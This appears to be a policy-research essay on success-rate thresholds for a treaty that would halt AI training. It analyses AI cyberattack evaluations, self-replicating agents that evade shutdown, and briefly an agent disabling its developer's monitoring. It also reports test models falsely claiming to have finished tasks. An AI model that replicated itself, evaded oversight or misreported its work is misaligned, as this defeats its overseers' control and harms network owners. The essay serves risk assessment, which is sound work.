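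For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the matching task was only about 1.2 to 1.35 times as long as the task the agent had to pass twice. The 95% intervals all lay below two, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. This suggests that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on. The results on the enlarged suite are less clear. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below two when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed. An interval entirely above two would have indicated a falling risk, but no model had one in any of the main analyses.

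The method depends on four main assumptions:

- **Independent runs:** once the task is fixed, one run's result must not depend on another's. A server fault that spoils several runs at once makes them agree more often, which looks like a rising risk. Zhao found no clear sign that runs started together agree more than runs started at different times, but the test would often miss a real effect.
- **A stable mix of difficulty:** easy and hard tasks must be mixed in the same way at every length, and evaluators must not rerun hard tasks more often than easy ones.
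- **The right curve:** the single-run success rate must really follow METR's type of curve.
- **Long tasks as extended short ones:** a two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so nobody can check this with its data.

Without the last assumption, the result may mean only that the difficulty of tasks for agents rises faster than the time people need to do them. Zhao says the data verify none of these assumptions, and that AI assistants did much of the derivation, which Zhao checked personally. The work is too new and too dependent on unverified assumptions to support a treaty clause about how agents fail. But the method needs only the result of each run on each task, so if an agreement required evaluators to publish those results as well as the fitted curve, others could calculate any-of-k and all-of-k success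 themselves.

### Two meanings of "80% success"

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, pointed out another ambiguity, which arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon of one hour could mean that the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls the "typical" meaning. It could also mean an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task picked at random, which Moss calls "marginal".

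Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds: easy, average and hard. An agent's odds of success are 16 times higher on the easy tasks than on the average ones, and 16 times lower on the hard ones. If it has a 50% chance on the average tasks, it has a 94% chance on the easy ones and a 6% chance on the hard ones. Its overall success rate is still 50%, so its 50% horizon is one hour under both meanings.

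A stronger agent might have an 80% chance of success on the average tasks, 98% on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. Its overall success rate would be only 66%, because easy tasks can raise its chance at most 20 percentage points above 80%, while hard tasks can lower it by up to 80. One hour is this agent's 80% horizon in the typical sense, but its marginal 80% horizon is shorter.

Moss estimated that the two 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten. The gap is larger for some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21 and 0.8 minutes) and the strongest model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5 (about 110 and 5 minutes). Assuming a steady exponential trend, Moss's model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 in the typical sense and October 2030 in the marginal sense. Two governments that signed the same text but interpreted it differently could therefore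 expect the halt 20 months apart.

Moss first assumed that METR's figures were the typical kind and therefore far too optimistic. Kwa replied that they are closer to marginal, because METR fits its curve to all the runs at each length and never calculates an average difficulty. Moss conceded that they are not typical but doubted that they are marginal either. Barry agreed with Kwa that they are closer to marginal, and with Moss that the marginal meaning is the right one. But Barry's marginal model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter.

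Barry suspected that the difference comes from the tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated, which included about 25 of the 30 longest. A four-hour task wrongly estimated at one hour looks like an exceptionally hard one-hour task. Moss's model treats such errors as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon, while Barry handled the estimated tasks separately. The factor of ten is therefore probably too high, but the two meanings still give different results at 80%, and nobody has settled how different.

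A treaty with an 80% threshold should state that 80% means the success rate on a randomly chosen task, since Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition of a horizon also uses a randomly chosen task. It should add that the rate applies to single attempts, because otherwise a party could argue that an agent passes only if it solves each task four times out of five. It also has to say how the task is chosen, because METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, ranging in size from one task to 20. Picking a task at random favours large families, whereas picking a family first gives each family the same weight. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. An annex to the treaty could adopt that rule, so that nobody can move the horizon by adding near-copies of easy or hard tasks without also changing the agreed weights.

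## Which harms can an attacker cause by trying repeatedly?

An attacker who can keep trying needs only a low success rate per attempt if attempts take little money or effort, the attacker can recognise success, failures neither expose nor disable the attacker, and there are many possible targets. Breaking into computer networks often meets all these conditions. Mass fraud does too, since a swindler loses almost nothing when a message goes unanswered. There are also measurements of how often AI agents succeed at network attacks.

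### When failure is affordable

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains why cyberattackers benefit from trying repeatedly. They usually know at once whether an attempt has worked, because it either gives them access or doesn't. The rewards can also cover the cost of many failed attempts. Ransomware alone brings criminals an estimated billion dollars or more a year.

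If an attempt costs c dollars and success is worth V dollars, trying is profitable on average whenever the success rate is above c/V. For a $200 attempt with a $100,000 payoff, the break-even rate is 0.2%. Real attackers face other deterrents, including the risk of prison, but many would still find an agent worth using long before its success rate reached 50%.

Wei and colleagues also distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that stay affected by earlier attempts. Someone who studies a private copy of a program can start again as often as they like, and nobody sees the failures. A live network may lock an intruder out after a few mistakes, so Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt for such targets. Many real targets fall in between, because their owners notice only some failures.

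### The chance of success before exposure

Let p be the single-attempt success rate and d the chance that a failure exposes the attacker and ends the campaign. An attempt succeeds with chance p. It fails and exposes the attacker with chance (1 − p)d. Otherwise the failure goes unnoticed, and the attacker is back at the start with the same prospects as before. The overall chance of success, P, must therefore satisfy P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P, which gives:

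P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Chance that a failure exposes the attacker (d) | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 63% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |

If failures never expose the attacker, an attacker with any p above zero is certain to succeed eventually. If the first failure always exposes the attacker, there is only one attempt, and its chance of success is p. The advantage of an 80% agent over a 50% agent shrinks from 30 percentage points in the bottom row to about four at d = 0.05.

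The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds of success before exposure are the odds of success on one attempt divided by d. An agent that only just meets a 50% threshold has one-to-one odds on each attempt. If one failure in four exposes the attacker, the odds of success before exposure are four to one, an 80% chance.

The formula assumes that p is the same on every attempt, but an agent's failures on one task tend to repeat. For the earlier agent whose tasks split in thirds, unlimited retries without penalty on one randomly chosen network raise the success rate from 50% to only 67%, whereas the formula gives 100%. At d = 0.5 the rate is 56%, compared with 67% in the table. Occasionally an earlier attempt helps a later one. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, describes one AI model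 saving time and money by building on a different model's earlier work on the same target.

When repeated attempts on one target tend to fail together, an attacker can regain most of the benefit of retrying by attacking many targets. Suppose an agent always succeeds against a third of networks and never against the others. Retrying on one network is useless, but an attacker who tries ten networks at random has a 98% chance of getting into at least one. Even an agent that can beat only 1% of networks would get into about ten out of a thousand. This helps only attackers who don't mind who the victim is, and it fails if every network shares a defence the agent cannot beat.

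In a campaign against many networks, an attacker blocked by one company can move on to the next. For the campaign as a whole, d should therefore count only failures that stop the attacker altogether, for example because the police make an arrest. Such failures can be far less likely than detection by one victim, unless victims warn each other quickly.

Automation makes such campaigns easier to run. Ben Dewar-Powell, head of information security at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, said attacks that once took weeks could take hours and run in parallel. He expected this to "completely change the economics", according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*.

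A task horizon does not account for the number of attempts. A thousand attempts with a 5% success rate produce as many successes on average as a hundred with a 50% success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) treats the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year as separate risk factors. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would increase the factors in one of the paper's models, their answers varied especially widely for these two.

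### AISI's simulated networks

AISI builds small simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and tells agents to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

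AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps over all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and in December AISI published results on a harder range, Zero Energy.

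| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
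| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If an agreement had required a halt once a model could do this task at a 50% or 80% success rate, the April result of three successes in ten would not have triggered it. Yet all three successes were completed attacks, and an attacker who could make ten attempts without consequences would have needed only one success. The newer version's 6 out of 10 would have met a 50% requirement but not an 80% one. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since an agent with a true rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times about 17% of the time.

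These networks had no active defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty for the agents. AISI therefore measured p with d at zero. AISI says it cannot tell from the April result whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy was a step towards such a system. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. It has automated protection software and, unlike The Last Ones, no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

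Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed every run of the simulation and GPT-6 Astra completed all but one, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. A setup error had given both models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI security team was responding to the intrusion.

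Success on a particular attack can also rise abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra completed it every time. The estimated delay of about eleven months between a 50% and an 80% threshold applies to a whole task suite, so dependable success at a given attack could come less than eleven months after the first success.

### What an attempt costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security reports. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. AISI gave the token budget for The Last Ones in its April and May posts, but no price.

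Easier tasks cost far less. Sperisen and colleagues used models publicly available in April 2026 to solve all the challenges from an earlier RAND study, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In that earlier study, people with up to eight hours and help from August 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges. The models needed minimal human supervision, mostly to deal with stalled processes.

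If each attempt costs $429, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time costs about $4,300 per success, and one that succeeds 1% of the time costs about $43,000. These figures assume that failures cost no more than successes, but a failing agent may continue until it has spent its whole budget. Prices are falling. At the median prices, a success with GPT-6 Astra costs about two and a half times as much as one with its successor. Cheaper runs let an attacker make more attempts, which can cause more harm even if the model's task horizon does not change.

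### Why AISI reports cyber horizons at 80%

AISI also calculates task horizons for cybersecurity, using shorter tasks that each test a separate skill. It timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The May post focuses on the 80% horizon without giving a reason. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend by a wide margin. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months at both 50% and 80% success, so the choice of level did not affect that estimate of the speed of progress.

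The 80% level probably has a practical advantage, because a 50% horizon is longer and would lie even further beyond the tasks that AISI can test. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

A lower success threshold would show when an attack first becomes possible, which is much earlier than when it becomes reliable. AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. If its success curve had a slope between 0.8 and 1, its 50% horizon would be between about 60 and 90 minutes, and its 10% horizon between about 10 and 24 hours. An official who saw only the 80% horizon might assume the model can do only small tasks, but the 10% horizon would matter more to an attacker with enough targets. The 10% estimate depends heavily on the slope, and part of its range exceeds the length of AISI's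 longest task.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, reports cyber horizons at 50% success. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it tested ten security professionals and found horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. With a slope of 0.8, a model with a three-hour horizon would succeed in about one in six attempts at a 20-hour task.

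The computing budget matters as well as the success rate. AISI limits each attempt at these tasks to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on The Last Ones, so that it can compare old and new models. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks under that limit and all six without it. AISI says success rates without the limit are so high that it cannot calculate horizons. An attacker has no reason to respect the limit, so horizons measured under it understate what the model can do for an attacker, at any success rate.

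Other cybersecurity tests count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. According to a table by Wei and colleagues, Cybench allowed 3 attempts, a joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 allowed 10, and Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 30. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 3. AISI instead gives models 5 attempts per task and reports the average success rate. A reader who compares these scores without checking the number of attempts could easily mistake the effect of extra attempts for greater capability.

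### The case for a level below 50%

The exposure formula is a direct argument for setting the halt threshold below 50% success. An attacker has an even chance of succeeding before exposure when the odds of success on a single attempt equal d, the probability that a failure exposes the attacker. That happens at a success rate of 33% if half of all failures expose the attacker, 20% if a quarter do, and 9% if a tenth do. The rate is 50% only if the first failure always ends the campaign.

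At a slope of 0.8 and a doubling time of 129 days, models reach any given task length at 20% success between ten and eleven months before they reach it at 50%. If one failure in four would expose an attacker who keeps trying, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding before being exposed throughout that period, before a 50% threshold took effect. Correlated failures shorten the period for a single target, and a wide choice of targets lengthens it again.

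A halt to training would also leave existing models in use. The last model below a 50% threshold could still succeed in almost half of its attempts at tasks of the chosen length, for as long as anyone could run it. Many people may be able to run a model that capable. AISI found in 2026 that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. No provider monitors people who run such a model on their own computers, so there is one less way to catch an attacker.

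An attacker can cause some harms by succeeding only once, however many attempts fail first. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular, a security testing company, is reporting the flaws to the people responsible for fixing them. If a criminal finds such a flaw first, every system with that software is vulnerable until someone fixes the flaw.

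One counterargument is that a failed attempt against a real target can get the attacker caught. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results do not show "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". A good team catches more failed runs and also interrupts some that would otherwise have succeeded. If it cuts an agent's success rate from 30% to 10% and catches half of the failures, the overall chance of success for an attacker who keeps retrying falls from certainty to 18%. Because the median run takes 15 hours, even a team that took several hours to react could stop many attacks if it noticed them.

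Experience so far gives this reply some support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who observe that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. But the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about smaller attacks. In December 2026, Engadget reported that an attack using AI had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

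The reply is convincing for a well-guarded target but much weaker for targets in general. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker who will accept any victim can look for these weaker networks. Even for well-guarded networks, nobody yet knows how large d is, because the ranges had no defenders to catch the agents. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders, and AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges.

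A drawback of requiring only a low success rate is that it would halt training because of attacks that rarely succeed and may do limited damage, while most draft agreements aim to prevent loss of control over AI. The case for going below 50% is therefore strongest for attacks in which a single success could be catastrophic and failures are hard to notice.

Lowering the required success rate to 10% would make the two-month threshold trigger much earlier. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview to tasks of two working months gives a success rate of about 8%, so a 10% threshold would have been close to triggering in April 2026, the month in which AISI first reported a completed attack on The Last Ones. At 50%, the trend used earlier doesn't reach two months until about October 2027. But the 8% figure comes from extending the curve far beyond the task suite's reliable range. Drafters could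 get much the same timing from a 50% threshold at about 22 hours, which is far closer to the length of tasks that evaluators can run.

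## How reliable must a self-replicating agent be?

A self-replicating agent can spread only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone shuts it down. The success rate this requires depends on how fast defenders act, because a faster shutdown leaves each copy fewer attempts. If each copy gets ten attempts, a rate just above 10% is enough, but if it gets only two, the rate must be above 50%.

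The concern is that an agent could obtain computing power and keep copies of itself running on it without its developer's consent. To stop them, defenders would have to find and disable every copy. METR began to study this in July 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR's 2024 work on rogue replication with defining autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

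METR's 2023 version allowed an agent to build new agents that run through a developer's online service, instead of stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Those copies stop when the developer closes the account, so an agent that has a copy of its own weights is harder to shut down.

### The branching-process argument

A branching process is a mathematical model of a population in which each member independently leaves a random number of successors. In 2005, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi applied it to computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. They derived the condition under which a worm dies out and based a containment strategy on it.

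Suppose each copy of an agent makes n attempts to set up another copy before defenders shut it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each copy then leaves np successors on average. The population can sustain growth only if np is above 1, so the agent's success rate must exceed 1/n. Below that rate, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the population eventually dies out.

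Even when np is above 1, the first copy may be unlucky and leave no successors. Let q be the chance that the whole line descending from one copy dies out. An attempt leaves no lasting line if it fails, which has probability 1 − p, or if it succeeds but the new copy's line dies out, which has probability pq. The original copy's line dies out only if this happens on all n attempts, so:

q = (1 − p + pq)^n

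The chance of dying out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. For n = 3 and p = 0.5, it is √5 − 2, or about 24%. For n = 2 and p = 0.8, it is 1/16, or about 6%. The average number of successors is similar (1.5 and 1.6), but the less reliable agent is more likely to die out from early failures.

| Attempts per copy (n) | Dies out at p = 20% | Dies out at p = 50% | Dies out at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
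| 2 | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 3 | 100% | 24% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.1% | almost never |

Starting with several founders nearly removes the difference in extinction risk between the two worked cases. A population with k founders dies out only if all k lines die out, which happens with probability q^k. With three founders, that risk falls from 24% to 1.3% for the 50% agent and from 6% to 0.02% for the 80% agent. With five founders, both populations survive more than 99.9% of the time.

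But extra founders can't keep a population from dying out if its np is 1 or less. The choice between 50% and 80% therefore matters most when copies get between 1.25 and 2 attempts on average, a range in which only the 80% agent can spread.

### How many attempts a copy might get

Air and colleagues found that copying a model to a new machine took 30 to 60 minutes. They compare this with the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, which is ten days. A copy that worked nonstop for ten days could make 240 to 480 attempts, so a success rate of 0.2% to 0.4% would be enough for growth.

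Real copies would probably get far fewer useful attempts. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs a server with powerful graphics processors, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the most likely bottleneck is finding such servers that are also reachable and badly protected. Large transfers may also attract attention long before the tenth day. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop.

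Smaller models could run on more kinds of devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could run on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. One small model got a copy running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such models to take days to double, which gives defenders more time, but a slow agent can still spread if it gets enough attempts before anyone removes it.

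### Where the simple model breaks down

The formula treats attempts as independent. This is reasonable if each copy tries different targets chosen at random, even if the agent would always get the same result on any given target. But the copies share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, so the assumption is wrong if they all meet the same obstacle.

Suppose there are three equally likely situations: the copies succeed on every attempt, on no attempt, or on half of their attempts. The average success rate is still 50%. With three attempts per copy, five founders survive only 67% of the time, because adding founders doesn't help when none can succeed. With two attempts per copy, however, the population survives a third of the time, although the simple formula puts its chance at zero. When copies share failures, the average success rate can therefore make survival look either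 more or less likely than it is.

Defenders may also react faster once they notice the copies, which reduces n, the number of attempts each copy makes, as the population grows. Agents with a 50% success rate stop multiplying when n falls to 2, and those with an 80% rate stop when it falls to 1.25. When n is 1, even an agent that never fails can only replace itself. Reliability still affects how long the population lasts. If 1,000 copies are running when n falls to 1, about 107 remain after ten generations at 80% success, but only about one at 50%.

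A third complication is that replication has several stages. An agent might have to obtain its weights, find a computer, install itself and keep its access. The table is calculated for four independent stages with the same success rate. If one failure ends the whole attempt, the chance of completing all four is that rate raised to the fourth power. If the agent can retry a failed stage, the chance is much higher.

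| Success rate at each stage | Whole attempt, if one failure ends it | Whole attempt, with up to three tries per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 59% |
| 80% | 41% | 97% |

If one failure ends the attempt, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time at each stage needs more than 16 attempts per copy to spread, while one that succeeds 80% of the time needs about two and a half. With three tries at each stage, the 50% agent needs fewer than two attempts. But retries take time, and they help less if an agent that fails a stage once is likely to fail it again.

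A halt threshold must therefore distinguish success at each stage from success at the whole process. A model could pass the test for each stage 80% of the time and still fail more than half of its attempts at the whole process.

### Tests of the separate stages

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, measures the components separately. AISI worked backwards from successful replication to four necessary capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running out of human control. It then wrote 20 families of tasks, simulating outside services where possible, and tested seven leading models.

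The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest variants. These scores count a task as passed if at least one of 10 attempts succeeds, so an agent whose attempts were independent could pass 50% with a single-attempt success rate of only about 7%. The scores can therefore help show whether an agent could ever complete a stage, but they are little help in judging whether every copy could do so reliably.

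The models did well at renting computers from cloud providers and handling cryptocurrency. They never passed the identity checks that financial services require, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures were unrelated to ability, as when models reported finishing without having done anything, or refused to continue after detecting that the environment was simulated.

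In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests took place in controlled settings, and AISI judged that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If an attempt had four stages, each with a 60% chance of success, and one failure ended it, the whole attempt would have a 13% chance of success. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to do so unprompted.

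### Tests of the whole process

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the process from start to finish in 2026. They told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model on it. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model and release | Runs that produced a working copy |
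|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Claude models' success rate at self-replication rose from 16% to 81% in three months, so one release took them past 50% and apparently past 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 had only 36 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Most of the improvement came in the final stage, getting the copy to respond. Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed there, although it broke into the server in every run and transferred the weights in 86% of them. Averaging its success rates across the stages would have hidden how close it was to replicating.

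A copy that refuses has also failed to replicate. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4 and from 81% to about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6. But people who release an agent deliberately can avoid many refusals by changing the instructions, and anyone with a model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. One of the Qwen models produced a working copy in 19% of its runs, again without refusals. Copies produced a second generation in 9% of runs and a third in 6%. At those rates, each copy would have to make more than five attempts for the population to grow at first, then more than 11, then more than 16.

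Each generation faced a different weakness in the target, so the decline doesn't show that the copies had become less capable. The later copies broke in more often than the original but completed the installation less often. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to transfers that took too long or agents that ran out of working memory.

In a separate demonstration, after a single instruction from the researchers, a smaller Qwen model spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. This shows that repeated copying is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds.

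The researchers told the agents where to find the targets, which all had a planted weakness and no active defences. The measured success rates are therefore likely to be much higher than they would be against typical company servers. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said even moderate monitoring could make the results far less alarming.

Zhou and Freeman also found that small models, with up to 30 billion parameters, could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that these tests left out some security steps. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match this performance by the end of the year if they kept improving at their historical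 rate.

### Starting, spreading and lasting

A low success rate can be enough for an agent to start replicating, because only one attempt has to succeed. A person who releases an agent deliberately can try again after each failure or launch many agents at once. An agent acting without permission inside a company has fewer chances if a failure exposes it, as the exposure formula for attackers shows. Even then, the success rate that matters for starting is below 50% unless the first failure usually ends the attempt. A threshold based on the 80% horizon would give a later warning than one based on 50% or a lower rate.

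The number of copies starts to grow when the success rate per attempt exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of attempts each copy gets. If each copy gets ten attempts, the relevant measure is the 10% horizon for the complete process of making another copy. A 50% threshold would match the start of growth only if each copy got about two attempts. At a slope of 0.8 and a doubling time of 129 days, models would reach 10% success on a task of any given length about 17 months before they reached 50%, and about 27 months before 80%. These delays describe an average trend, and Claude's jump from 16% to 81% shows that success at one particular process can rise much faster.

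The 80% horizon is most useful to negotiators for judging whether an agent's copies can survive. Once defenders are looking for them, each copy gets fewer attempts, and a single mistake is more likely to reveal it. The evidence from 2025 and early 2026 fits this distinction between surviving and getting started. AISI found models better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

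An 80% success rate on ordinary software tasks would still be weak evidence that a self-replicating agent could survive, because those tasks don't require it to stay hidden. Evaluators would have to measure how often the agent completes the whole replication process while defenders respond to it, and report how many attempts each copy made before the defenders caught it.

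## Which harms need reliable completion?

An agent needs a high success rate to cause harm if it gets only one attempt, if its mistakes pass unnoticed into later work, or if checking its results takes as much effort as doing the work. Physical weapons work can have all three features. Whether automated AI research has them is disputed, because researchers and automatic tests can discard an agent's failures before they do damage.

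### Harms that allow one attempt

If the first failure ends a campaign, the attacker's chance of success is the agent's single-attempt success rate, so an 80% agent keeps its full advantage over a 50% agent. An agent that tries to disable its developer's monitoring could have only one attempt, since the developer might shut it down if it fails.

Whether anyone would rely on the weaker agent depends on how much they would lose if it failed. Suppose success gains V and failure loses L. An attempt has a positive expected value if the odds of success are above L/V. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, which is the break-even point for someone who would lose four times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding. A government that plans to sabotage a rival might be that cautious, because discovery could start a war. A group with little to lose might accept odds much worse than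 even.

An agent with a 50% chance of completing a catastrophic attack is dangerous even if it can try only once. A cautious attacker may wait until that chance reaches 80%, but the risk can become unacceptable to everyone else well before then.

### How errors build up in a chain

A project with many steps fails if one step goes wrong and nobody notices. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes ten steps in a row only 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it completes twenty steps 36% of the time. To have an even chance of completing twenty, it needs to succeed at each step about 97% of the time.

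The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable once an agent is good. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps, as in Ord's half-life model.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, and they also tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then repeatedly told them which words' numbers to add to a running total, so the models needed no plan or knowledge of their own. Models that made almost no mistakes at the start still became less accurate as the task went on, although larger models stayed accurate for longer.

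Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more errors on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. For an agent that has it, multiplying the success rates of separate steps overestimates the chance of completing the whole task, because an early error makes later ones more likely.

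Checking between steps can help more than using a better agent. Suppose a check catches a share c of wrong results, and the agent repeats the step whenever the check finds an error. The odds that an accepted result is correct are then the odds of success on one try divided by 1 − c. This is the exposure formula with an uncaught error in place of exposure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of four to one, and a check that catches nine errors in ten raises them to forty to one.

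The table shows how often an agent completes all ten steps correctly.

| Success rate at each step | No checks | Checks catch 50% of errors | Checks catch 90% | Checks catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 39% | 91% |
| 80% | 11% | 31% | 78% | 98% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 95% | 99% |

With checks that catch 99% of errors, the 50% agent is more likely to complete the ten steps correctly than a 95% agent without checks. It needs about 20 runs to do so, which is acceptable if each run uses few resources.

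The calculation assumes that checks never reject correct work and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Real agents often fail the same task repeatedly, so they may get stuck at one step. A good check still catches errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a person can see the delay and step in. A second copy of the same model is a riskier checker because it may overlook the errors the first copy makes.

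### When checking is expensive

Suppose a person needs ten hours for a task. They can instead spend two hours checking an agent's result, and do the task themselves if it is wrong. If the agent succeeds half the time, the person spends seven hours on average, two on checking and five on redoing failed tasks.

In general, the agent saves time if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time needed to do the work. If a check takes a tenth as long as the work, an agent that succeeds one time in five is useful. If the check takes nine tenths as long, the agent must succeed more than 90% of the time.

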